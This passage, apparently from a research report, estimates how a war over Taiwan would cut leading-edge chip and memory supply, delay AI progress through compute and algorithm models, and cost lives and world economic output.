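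TSMC has had trouble moving its expertise before, even in peacetime. It opened the WaferTech fab in Washington state in the 1990s, and its founder, Morris Chang, later described the start as chaos. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC needed four years to get the plant running normally, with help from experienced managers from Taiwan. Companies rebuilding without those people would probably need several years more than that best case of four years. If thousands of engineers escaped, they could shorten that time by training others.

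### Memory and packaging

Losing Taiwan would also reduce the supply of memory. Micron makes much of its memory there, and SK hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest HBM stacks. SK hynix could go back to older designs or move the layer to another foundry, which might take a year or two. Samsung makes its own bottom layer, so it would be best placed to keep supplying AI companies.

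A new memory fab takes about as long to build as any other fab. If South Korea's memory fabs were also lost, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could outlast the shortage of processors, because Micron alone would have to supply the world while rebuilding some of its own production.

Packaging plants are simpler than fabs and can open sooner. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a large plant in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028. Intel already has its own packaging method, which joins chips with small silicon bridges rather than one large layer of silicon. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* describes packaging as Intel's first big opportunity, because a cloud company can give Intel this work without trusting it to make the processor. Engineers would still have to redesign and test the package, which could take about a year. For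 the first year or two after the loss of Taiwan, packaging might limit the supply of AI chips more than processors would.

### What past outages show

Fabs have recovered from earthquakes and power cuts surprisingly fast:

| Event | What happened to production | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Power cuts shut Hsinchu Science Park | 6 days |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | TSMC stopped its machines and evacuated some staff | More than 70% of machines within 10 hours, most of the rest within days |
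| Texas freeze, 2021 | Samsung's Austin fab lost power | About 6 weeks |
| Renesas fire in Naka, Japan, 2021 | Fire and smoke damaged part of a clean room | About 4 weeks to restart, 14 weeks to full capacity |
| Japan earthquake, 2011 | The quake damaged the same Renesas site | Almost 3 months to restart, 6 to 7 months for full supply |

These outages still did a lot of harm. Memory prices tripled after the 1999 earthquake, according to BCG and SIA, and in 2020 a one-hour power cut at a Taiwanese fab affected 10% of the world's supply of ordinary memory. The Renesas plant made chips for cars, so the 2011 earthquake and the 2021 fire forced carmakers around the world to cut production.

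The 2011 Renesas case is the closest to war damage, but it also had the most outside help. Carmakers and suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to repair the plant. Renesas could order replacement machines from manufacturers that had few other emergencies, and it could move some production to its other fabs. The building was still standing, and Renesas's engineers knew how everything in it had worked before.

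In a war, most of these advantages would disappear. Nobody could safely bring in thousands of repair workers while missiles were falling. Every damaged fab would need the same machines at once. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* predicts that many of the engineers and suppliers who keep the fabs running would flee. SemiAnalysis expects a ban on equipment exports if China takes the island.

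TSMC's suppliers would also be in danger. A TSMC executive has said that the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. Having suppliers so close makes the fabs efficient in peacetime, but one war could damage both the fabs and the firms that would help repair them. Even one supplier's failure can disrupt a fab. In Arizona, an outage at a gas plant run by Linde sent impure gases into TSMC's fab and ruined wafers, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

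The past outages are therefore a good guide to how long an undamaged fab would take to restart after a blockade, but a much weaker one to how long it would take to replace dozens of ruined fabs whose staff have scattered.

### How much capacity would be left

The widely repeated figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips (e.g., Fortune, 2023) comes from 2019 data, before TSMC had a fab in Arizona and before Intel's chips were advanced enough to count. Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore* reports that all three companies have now reached the newest generation, 2-nanometer class chips. Today, 10% to 20% of leading-edge capacity is plausibly outside Taiwan, although some of it has poor yields.

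The estimates below combine that range with the building times above. They are estimates of how long output would take to return to its pre-war level, which would still be far below what the world would have been making by then without a war.

| What the war takes away | Leading-edge capacity left | Time to regain pre-war output |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports, in a blockade that leaves the fabs intact | 10–20% during the blockade, nearly all of it afterward | 3 to 12 months after the blockade ends |
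| Taiwan's fabs | 10–20% | 4 to 6 years, or 7 to 10 if few engineers escape |
| Taiwan's and South Korea's fabs | 5–15%, with very little HBM | 6 to 12 years |
| Taiwan's and America's fabs | 5–10%, mostly Samsung's | 5 to 10 years |
| Taiwan's and China's fabs | 10–20% | 4 to 10 years for the world, probably longer for China |

After a blockade, the fabs would need weeks to restart and then three to four months to finish their first new wafers. Recovery could take a year if staff had left the island or the machines had stood idle for a long time. These figures don't include the length of the blockade itself, which would add to the total delay.

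Losing South Korea would be especially bad for AI because it would remove most of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as well as Samsung's foundry. Tom's Hardware reported one analyst's hypothetical scenario in which a war devastates both Taiwan and South Korea, sets electronics back 15 to 20 years and leaves China as the leading supplier. Recovery would take that long only if the engineers, equipment makers and surviving fabs elsewhere contributed very little.

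Losing Chinese fabs would hardly affect the world's supply of leading-edge chips, but it would remove many cheap ones. Servers and chipmaking machines also need cheap chips for tasks such as controlling power, so the loss could slow rebuilding everywhere.

### Who would still make AI chips

TSMC's fabs in Arizona would become the most valuable in the world. Only one was in volume production by December 2026. The third was due to start receiving its machines in September 2027, and TSMC had broken ground on the fifth and committed to investing $265 billion in the United States. The later a war came, the more of these fabs would be running or at least have walls and a roof.

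Even the first fab could produce about 7.5 million H100-equivalents a year if it used its Apple wafers for AI chips. It makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). At about 1 square centimeter each, those chips take up as much silicon as 12.5 million large AI processors, of which perhaps 6 million would work after allowing for defects and waste at the edges of the wafers. That would be enough for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell modules, which use two such processors each and count as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

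That would be a bit more than half of the AI computing power sold in 2025. Nvidia has already made Blackwell wafers in Arizona, so production there would not need a redesign or a first set of masks. This is an upper limit because it assumes that Apple gives up all its wafers and that somebody can package the processors and supply the memory. Still, AI companies used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers before, so 10–20% of the world's leading-edge fabs could give them far more than 10–20% of their old supply of processors.

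TSMC's Arizona fab still depended heavily on materials from Asia in late 2025, because most of the company's raw-material suppliers had not set up plants in Arizona. Engineers in Taiwan also helped run the fab. If it lost the materials and the engineers' help at once, its output could fall when more chips were needed.

Samsung would be the obvious alternative to TSMC if South Korea stayed out of the war. It makes processors and HBM and also packages chips, so it could in principle build a whole AI chip module by itself. But it has been working to improve the yields of its newest process, and yields matter even more for big AI processors than for phone chips. Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona. Few outside customers have trusted it with their best designs, though many would if TSMC had nothing to sell them.

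Japan would become more useful over time. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reports that TSMC intends to make more advanced chips at a new Japanese plant than it first planned. But chipmaking is shifting away from Taiwan slowly. SIA expected the United States to triple its chipmaking capacity between 2022 and 2032, which would raise its share of the world's total only from 10% to 14%.

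### How the balance between the United States and China could shift

The loss of Taiwan would mostly hurt American companies, because Huawei's chips aren't made there. China's fabs would probably survive if the war were mainly about sovereignty rather than AI, since the United States would have less reason to bomb the Chinese mainland and would fear nuclear escalation.

In 2026, Nvidia makes at least 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. If Nvidia lost 90% of its output, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 to 1. If Huawei then doubled its production while Nvidia's stayed flat, the ratio would fall to about 1.25 to 1. Nvidia might keep more than 10% of its output by taking over Apple's wafers, or less if packaging failed.

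The existing stock of chips would shift much more slowly. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents when the war starts, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China. The United States has 36 million and China has 5 million. Huawei probably makes less than 1 million a year, but suppose China adds 1 million in the first year and doubles its production every year after that, while the United States adds none at all. China would catch up after five years:

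5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 36 million.

Those assumptions are generous to China. By then American companies would have had five years to increase production in Arizona and move designs to Samsung and Intel. China's lack of good memory chips and of ASML's best machines would also hold it back. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* quotes the council's head, Wu Cheng-wen, who said Chinese fabs could barely make 7-nanometer chips, several generations behind TSMC's newest. As a Taiwanese official, Wu has some reason to stress the island's lead, and others put the gap at three years rather than ten. Even a three-year gap would make it hard for China to double its AI chip output every year.

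A war would also cause new chip shortages in China, because nearly all the American-designed chips it buys or smuggles come from Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that the United States would stop legal sales and crack down on smuggling. If Japan and the Netherlands also stopped supplying parts for the machines in Chinese fabs, production there could fall rather than rise.

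For the first few years, the United States would therefore probably keep a large lead in total compute if its data centers survived. If the two countries destroyed each other's fabs as well, neither could add many chips, and the larger American stock would matter even more. China would have the best chance of catching up if the war destroyed Taiwan's fabs but not China's and the United States struggled to expand chip production in Arizona, or if China also destroyed a large share of the chips already in American data centers.

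## How many years of AI progress the lost chips would cost

Chipmakers might need four to ten years to regain their pre-war output after losing Taiwan's fabs, but AI might be delayed by less. Developers could keep training models on the surviving chips, and researchers could look for ways to get more out of them. If AI progress has come mostly from adding chips, a halt in chipmaking would delay it by nearly as long as the halt lasted, but if it has come mostly from better ideas, it could continue at a slower pace.

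### Losing the chips but keeping the factories

Suppose the stock of AI compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, and an attack destroys 90% of it without harming any fabs. If the stock was 1 before the attack, the fabs would have added 2 over the next year, bringing it to 3. They still add 2 after the attack, so with the surviving 0.1 the stock ends the year at 2.1. Without the attack, it would have reached 2.1 about four months earlier. A year after the attack, compute is therefore about four months behind, down from more than two years on the day of the attack.

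In general, if the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and an attack destroys a share *f* of it, then *t* years later compute is behind its peacetime path by

−ln(1 − *f* · *g*^(−*t*)) / ln *g* years.

Growth has slowed since 2025. The stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compared with an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. When the stock grows more slowly, the fabs take longer to make up for a loss. The table's last row uses a growth rate from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which was published in 2025 and covers the years to 2027.

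| Yearly growth of the stock | Lag right after losing 90% | Lag a year later | Lag two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4 months | 1 month |
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2.25-fold | 2.8 years | 8 months | 3 months |

These figures assume that every new chip has a building and a power supply waiting for it. If the new chips sat in warehouses for two years, the world would have only a tenth of its old computing power during that time. At 2.6-fold annual growth, usable compute would be more than four years behind just before the first new chips started running. It would then catch up quickly as companies installed the backlog.

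### Losing the factories

If the fabs are destroyed too, each year without new chips puts compute another year behind its earlier trend. After five years, the world would be five years behind even if every data center had survived. If the attack had also destroyed 90% of installed chips, the world would be 7.4 years behind, assuming compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year.

Some fabs would probably survive, but they would not shorten the delay much. With the world's stock of compute growing 2.6-fold a year, chipmakers are producing almost as much per year as the world already has. Without the war, the stock would grow more than a hundredfold in five years. If chipmakers kept up a fifth of their current rate, it would roughly double in that time, leaving compute 4.3 years behind. If AI companies outbid phone makers for enough wafers to keep half of their old supply, the stock would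 roughly triple, and compute would be 3.7 years behind.

Epoch AI doubts that growth this fast can last, given how much the industry already spends. Slower peacetime growth would make the surviving fabs a bit more useful. If the stock would have grown by only 50% a year, keeping half the old supply would leave compute 3.3 years behind instead of 3.7.

Old chips would also wear out. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates, because in a fast-growing industry most of the compute comes from chips sold in the last two years. That would no longer be true after several years without new chips. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would be left after five years, which would set compute back about another half a year.

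The leading developers could put off a shortage by taking over other companies' chips. If a government raised OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute from about an eighth to half, OpenAI would have four times as much, equal to about a year's growth at its previous rate. But this would work only once, and there may be less compute to take over in a later war. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute today and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

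To estimate how far AI itself would fall behind, one also needs to know how progress depends on compute.

### A model of progress with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a simple model of this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. A system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

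The time horizon, *Y*, depends on the product of two things:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

*C* is the compute used to train the model, and *A* measures how good the algorithms are. If researchers find a method that achieves the same ability with half the compute, *A* doubles. The product *A* × *C* is the *effective compute*. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments:

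*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

*E* is the compute used for experiments, and *λ* describes how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery. If *λ* is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed of discovery, but if *λ* is 0.5, the speed rises by only 41%. *β* describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better. If *λ* and *β* are both 1, an algorithm that is twice as good takes twice as much experimental compute to improve by the same percentage.

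When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate, so both factors of effective compute depend on the supply of chips. From 2019 to 2025, compute grew exponentially and the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues show that, if their equations are right, these two trends imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

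They tested part of their model on two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon should therefore rise with compute in a straight line, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for an uneven balance between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

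This evidence is encouraging but limited. There were only 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the time horizons from other tests instead of measuring them directly. The line also flattened a little for the largest models. The test does not cover the second equation, which matters more in a war because it describes how fast algorithms would improve without new chips.

### What a slowdown would do

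Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

More demanding abilities are delayed longer because more of the work toward them falls in the slow period. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening they had seen in the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. These estimates assume a peacetime slowdown in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues present them mainly as an illustration, and the dates depend on spending plans from 2025.

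One objection to the model is that it leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added them, assuming that OpenAI's staff would keep growing by 60% a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth entirely would slow the time horizon's growth by about 90% once progress had settled to its new pace. On these numbers, hiring more people would make up for little of the lost compute growth.

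The rule that progress is proportional to the growth of compute would work poorly at the start of a war. It would predict no progress while the supply of compute was frozen, even though researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had. The second equation is better for a sudden freeze.

Take *λ* = *β* = 1, and suppose a developer's compute has been quadrupling every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025. In peacetime, its algorithms would also improve fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. Now suppose a war freezes its compute for three years. With the same amount of experimental compute each year, *A* rises by the same amount each year. If *A* is 1 at the start, that amount is ln 4, or about 1.39, so after three years *A* has reached

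1 + 3 × 1.39 = 5.2.

In a normal year, training compute and algorithms would each have grown fourfold, and effective compute 16-fold. The 5.2-fold improvement during the freeze is therefore worth

ln 5.2 / ln 16 = 0.6 years

of normal progress. The delay is 2.4 years when the freeze ends. If compute then starts quadrupling again, the delay grows to 2.7 years after one more year and 2.9 after two, and it approaches three years in the long run. The discoveries made during the freeze matter less and less, because the developer would have made them quickly anyway with larger experiments.

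The estimated delay doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. Halving both gives 2.2 years at the end of the freeze, and doubling both gives 2.6. The estimate depends far more on the assumption that experimental compute is what limits new algorithms.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it falls about 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 4- to 8-fold for Meta's Llama models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

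Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute and tests of AI ability become too easy after a few years.

MIRI's figure is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve after a war. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, but someone has to train the larger model first. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the compute. Distillation would help many people use scarce chips well after a war, but it would do less to produce models better than any that already existed.

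Contrary to Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms might improve at the same rate regardless of compute. In that case, assuming compute normally quadruples each year, AI would advance during a compute freeze at 44% of its usual speed if algorithms improve threefold a year, and at 62% if they improve tenfold. The table compares the resulting delays with those from the model above.

| What happens to algorithms | Delay from a three-year freeze | Delay from a five-year freeze |
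|---|---|---|
| They depend on experimental compute (*λ* = *β* = 1) | 2.4 years, approaching 3 | 4.3 years, approaching 5 |
| They improve threefold a year regardless | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| They improve tenfold a year regardless | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

### Whether good ideas need a lot of chips

Some of the best evidence for the shorter delays comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study of how researchers developed 36 innovations used in two leading open model families, Llama and DeepSeek. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any compute, in most cases because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from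 experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

The compute needed for algorithmic innovations is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s by 2028, still a tiny fraction of the world's stock. If a war left 5 million H100-equivalents running, researchers could carry out 5,000 projects of that size at once. Barnett adds that researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, and concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

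The study probably underestimates how much computing power innovation takes. It counts only the experiments in published papers, so it misses most failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether an idea also helps large models. It leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after its initial training. It also gives each innovation equal weight, although a few may have mattered far more than the rest.

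*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped large models much more than small ones. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small test and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2023 gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

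This helps explain how an innovation that takes few chips to invent can still depend on a large supply of them. Eight chips were enough to develop the Transformer, but most of its benefit came as companies trained larger models. If a war stopped models from growing, researchers might still invent something comparable, but they would get only the benefit that appears at the size they could already train. Much of what the published estimates count as algorithmic progress would then stop along with chip production.

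Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas are worth using. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that they would have to test an algorithm at many sizes to learn how its benefit changes with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, similarly reports that researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

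But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on very small models, and Epoch AI notes that their main result extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain a large part of the progress that others have credited to algorithms. Ho points out that AI improved considerably in the year to February 2026 even though training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep improving their data during a chip shortage, although they now generate some of it with AI models, which also takes compute.

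This evidence suggests that the tenfold row in the table overstates progress without chips. For a five-year freeze, a delay of three to five years seems more likely than a two-year delay, as long as people still do most of the research.

### AI that does its own research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so human researchers and their experiments could be a poor guide to the future. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how much its coding agents speed up its own work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also found signs of faster work in the public code of OpenAI's coding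 tool, Codex. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of working days on which contributors added very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8%.

It is harder to tell how much faster research is going as a result. METR (2026) explains that most tests of AI research ability have no human scores to compare with, or have them only for a fixed number of hours. The problems in these tests are often much simpler than those at a leading company. Experiments that compare researchers' productivity with and without AI are also very difficult to run.

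These agents need chips too. Top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for agents, Udinmwen reports. In a shortage, a developer would have to divide its chips among running AI researchers, running their experiments and training new models. Losing chips in a war could therefore reduce the supply of researchers as well as compute, which doesn't happen when the researchers are people.

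Even so, AI could keep improving quickly on a fixed number of chips if it became good enough at research to improve its own software, with each improvement speeding up the next. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't happen, so their model would no longer apply if it did.

Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, often written *r*. If doubling the total research ever done doubles the software's efficiency, *r* is 1; if it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so four doublings take 15 months. With *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long, so four take seven and a half years. Ho reports that estimates of *r* are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

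A shortage of compute could stop such an explosion even if *r* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI developers can replace compute with researchers. In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. But in a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the best models, more researchers are nearly useless without more compute. They had too little data to settle which version is right.

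Other things could hold AI researchers back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labor, training data and several kinds of compute. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the limit for a company with millions of AI researchers might be how well they could divide up the work and combine the results. Some newer models leave out the limits that a war would tighten most. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers when AI can replace human researchers, but not shortages of compute for training or experiments.

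Ho thinks these limits on compute would probably prevent a software explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold within a single year. That would make up for the chips lost in any of the examples above. If such an explosion is possible, the delay from a war depends mostly on whether the war comes before or after the explosion starts.

### How close AI is when the war begins

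A war would delay an ability that was a year away much less than one that was five years away. To see why, let *k* be the level of AI ability and *C* the compute available for research, and suppose that

*dk*/*dt* = *C*^*p* × *f*(*k*).

The function *f*(*k*) accounts for AI speeding up research as it gets better. The exponent *p* describes how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. While people do most of the work, *p* might be around one-half, so losing three-quarters of the chips would halve the speed. Once AI does nearly all the research, *p* might be closer to 1, because the number of researchers would be roughly proportional to the number of chips.

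In this model, an ability arrives once *C*^*p*, added up over time, reaches a certain total. A war changes how long researchers take to reach that total, but not the total itself. The table assumes that compute would have quadrupled every year without a war, and that the war freezes it for five years without destroying any installed chips, after which it resumes quadrupling every year.

| When the ability would have arrived without a war | Delay if *p* = 1/2 | Delay if *p* = 1 |
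|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the war began | 0.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years after | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 years after | 4.2 years | 4.9 years |
| 5 years after | 4.8 years | 5.0 years |

An ability that was a year away needs only a little more research than the existing chips can do in a year, so it arrives during the freeze. One that was five years away needed a huge amount of compute from chips that didn't exist yet, so it arrives nearly five years late. A war over Taiwan in 2027 could therefore delay superintelligence by years if it would otherwise have come in 2032, but perhaps by only a few months if it would have come in 2028.

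The delay to an ability that is close depends heavily on how many of the chips already installed survive. If the war also destroyed 90% of them, an ability that was a year away would arrive 3.6 years late instead of 0.4 with *p* = 1/2, and 6.3 years late instead of 1.2 with *p* = 1.

Destroying chips would also delay AI less once a model could do AI research on its own. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress without any new large training run. If that progress needed few experiments, a small part of the surviving stock might be enough, and even a war that destroyed the fabs and most of the data centers would cause only a short delay. If it needed experiments on the scale of the largest models, the same war could still delay AI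 for years.

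## What the war would cost in lives and output

A war that stopped the world's chip factories would also kill people and make almost every country poorer. Most published estimates of deaths come from war games, while economists have modeled the lost output. Most of this work assumes that neither side uses nuclear weapons. If either side did, the death toll could be thousands of times higher.

### Deaths in an invasion

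The most detailed public estimates come from *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023), a CSIS report on a war game that simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The game was run 24 times. Players chose each side's strategy, and fixed rules based on published weapons data and evidence from past campaigns, such as Normandy, decided the battles. Three runs used the assumptions that the designers thought most likely. Most of the others used assumptions more favorable to China, such as a delayed American response. A typical run covered about three weeks of fighting.

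In two of the three base-case runs, the Chinese troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days because American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles had sunk the ships supporting them. China suffered about 7,000 casualties on land and lost 15,000 soldiers at sea. The designers assumed that a third of the land casualties and half of the soldiers lost at sea died, or roughly 9,800 people. About 3,200 Americans died, more than half as many as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

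In one run, Taiwan fought alone. Chinese forces took ten weeks to reach the presidential palace in Taipei, and far more soldiers died in the longer ground war than in the base case.

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), published by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, gives a larger set of numbers. It examines what a failed invasion would do to China after several months of heavy fighting. The casualty figures are assumptions in its scenario, not model results, so they show what specialists consider plausible.

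| Country | Base case of the CSIS game | Taiwan fights alone | German Marshall Fund scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22,000 casualties, about 9,800 of them deaths | 70,000 casualties on land, 23,100 of them deaths | About 100,000 military losses |
| Taiwan | 3,500 army casualties, about a third of them deaths | 85,000 army casualties, perhaps 28,000 of them deaths | 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties |
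| United States | 6,960 casualties, about 3,200 of them deaths | None | 5,000 military and 1,000 civilian losses |
| Japan | 112 aircraft and 26 ships | None | 1,000 military and 500 civilian losses |

The base case therefore implies about 14,000 military deaths, not counting Japan's or those in Taiwan's navy and air force. The German Marshall Fund scenario has more than 200,000 losses, though these may include the wounded. Much of the gap comes from how long the fighting lasts. The CSIS designers call their American figures a minimum, because the figures cover only the first three or four weeks and leave out fighting in the South China Sea. Wars can also last much longer than expected. Russia expected to defeat Ukraine quickly, and that war has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

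The CSIS figures cover only military personnel, but civilians would be in great danger too. In 21 of the 24 runs, China landed in the south of Taiwan, where its troops often had to fight for Tainan or Kaohsiung. Both cities have more than a million people, and TSMC has fabs in both. Even when Taiwan won, the island was left without electricity and basic services.

### Deaths in a blockade

A blockade could also kill thousands of people. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games set in 2028. In 21, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, with limits ranging from Chinese coast guards boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on mainland China, Guam and Japan. In the other five, players could escalate as they liked. Casualties reached the thousands even at the lower levels of escalation, and two of the five unrestricted games turned into a general war.

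CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) gives an example from the middle of that range, in which American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys but the fighting stayed at sea. Over 20 weeks, Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Taiwan's electricity production fell to 35% of normal before the convoys restored it.

If no ships got through, electricity would fall to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Food would last longer. The CSIS team found that it was still not a problem in week 26, because of large stocks and Taiwan's own farms. However, CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* estimates that the island imports about 70% of its food and has six months of stockpiles. Both accounts suggest that food would last for the first six months, but neither covers what would happen after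 that, or if China bombed the warehouses. Mark Cancian told FlightGlobal that a massive American airlift could keep people in Taiwan alive but couldn't save the economy.

Power cuts would probably kill people before hunger did, because hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators for medicine all need electricity. The CSIS casualty figures exclude these deaths because they cover only combat. About 200,000 people die in Taiwan in a normal year. If the death rate rose by a quarter during a six-month blockade, about 25,000 more people would die, which is more than the military deaths in the base case of the invasion game.

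The war games also leave out deaths caused by a world recession. Death rates in rich countries often fall during recessions, partly because people drive less and the air is cleaner, but families in poor countries may lose the money they need for food and medicine. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady, two World Bank economists, estimated that the 2009 financial crisis caused 30,000 to 50,000 infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. A war over Taiwan could do several times as much economic damage, so it might kill more people in countries far from the fighting than in battle.

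### What the world economy would lose

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. According to the report, which Insurance Journal reprinted, this would be worse than either the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. Two years earlier, Bloomberg had estimated $10 trillion (The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*).

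The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, also estimates that a full war would cost $10 trillion. In an article on its website, Vision of Humanity, it estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, of which China and Taiwan would bear $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg's blockade estimate is about twice as high.

| First-year fall in output | Bloomberg, war | Bloomberg, blockade | Institute for Economics and Peace, blockade |
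|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | Nearly 40% |
| South Korea | 23% | – | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | About 7% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | – |

The two blockade estimates differ most on Taiwan's own losses. Bloomberg's model assumes that the blockade lasts a year and stops all of Taiwan's chip exports. An island with a fifth of its normal electricity after nine weeks would surely lose more than an eighth of its output over that year, so the higher estimate is more believable for a total blockade. The lower one would fit a blockade that let some fuel through. Bloomberg's 40% figure for a war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts.

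Glaser and colleagues cite a more cautious estimate from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that even a limited conflict would cost at least $2–3 trillion.

### Lost chips and lost trade

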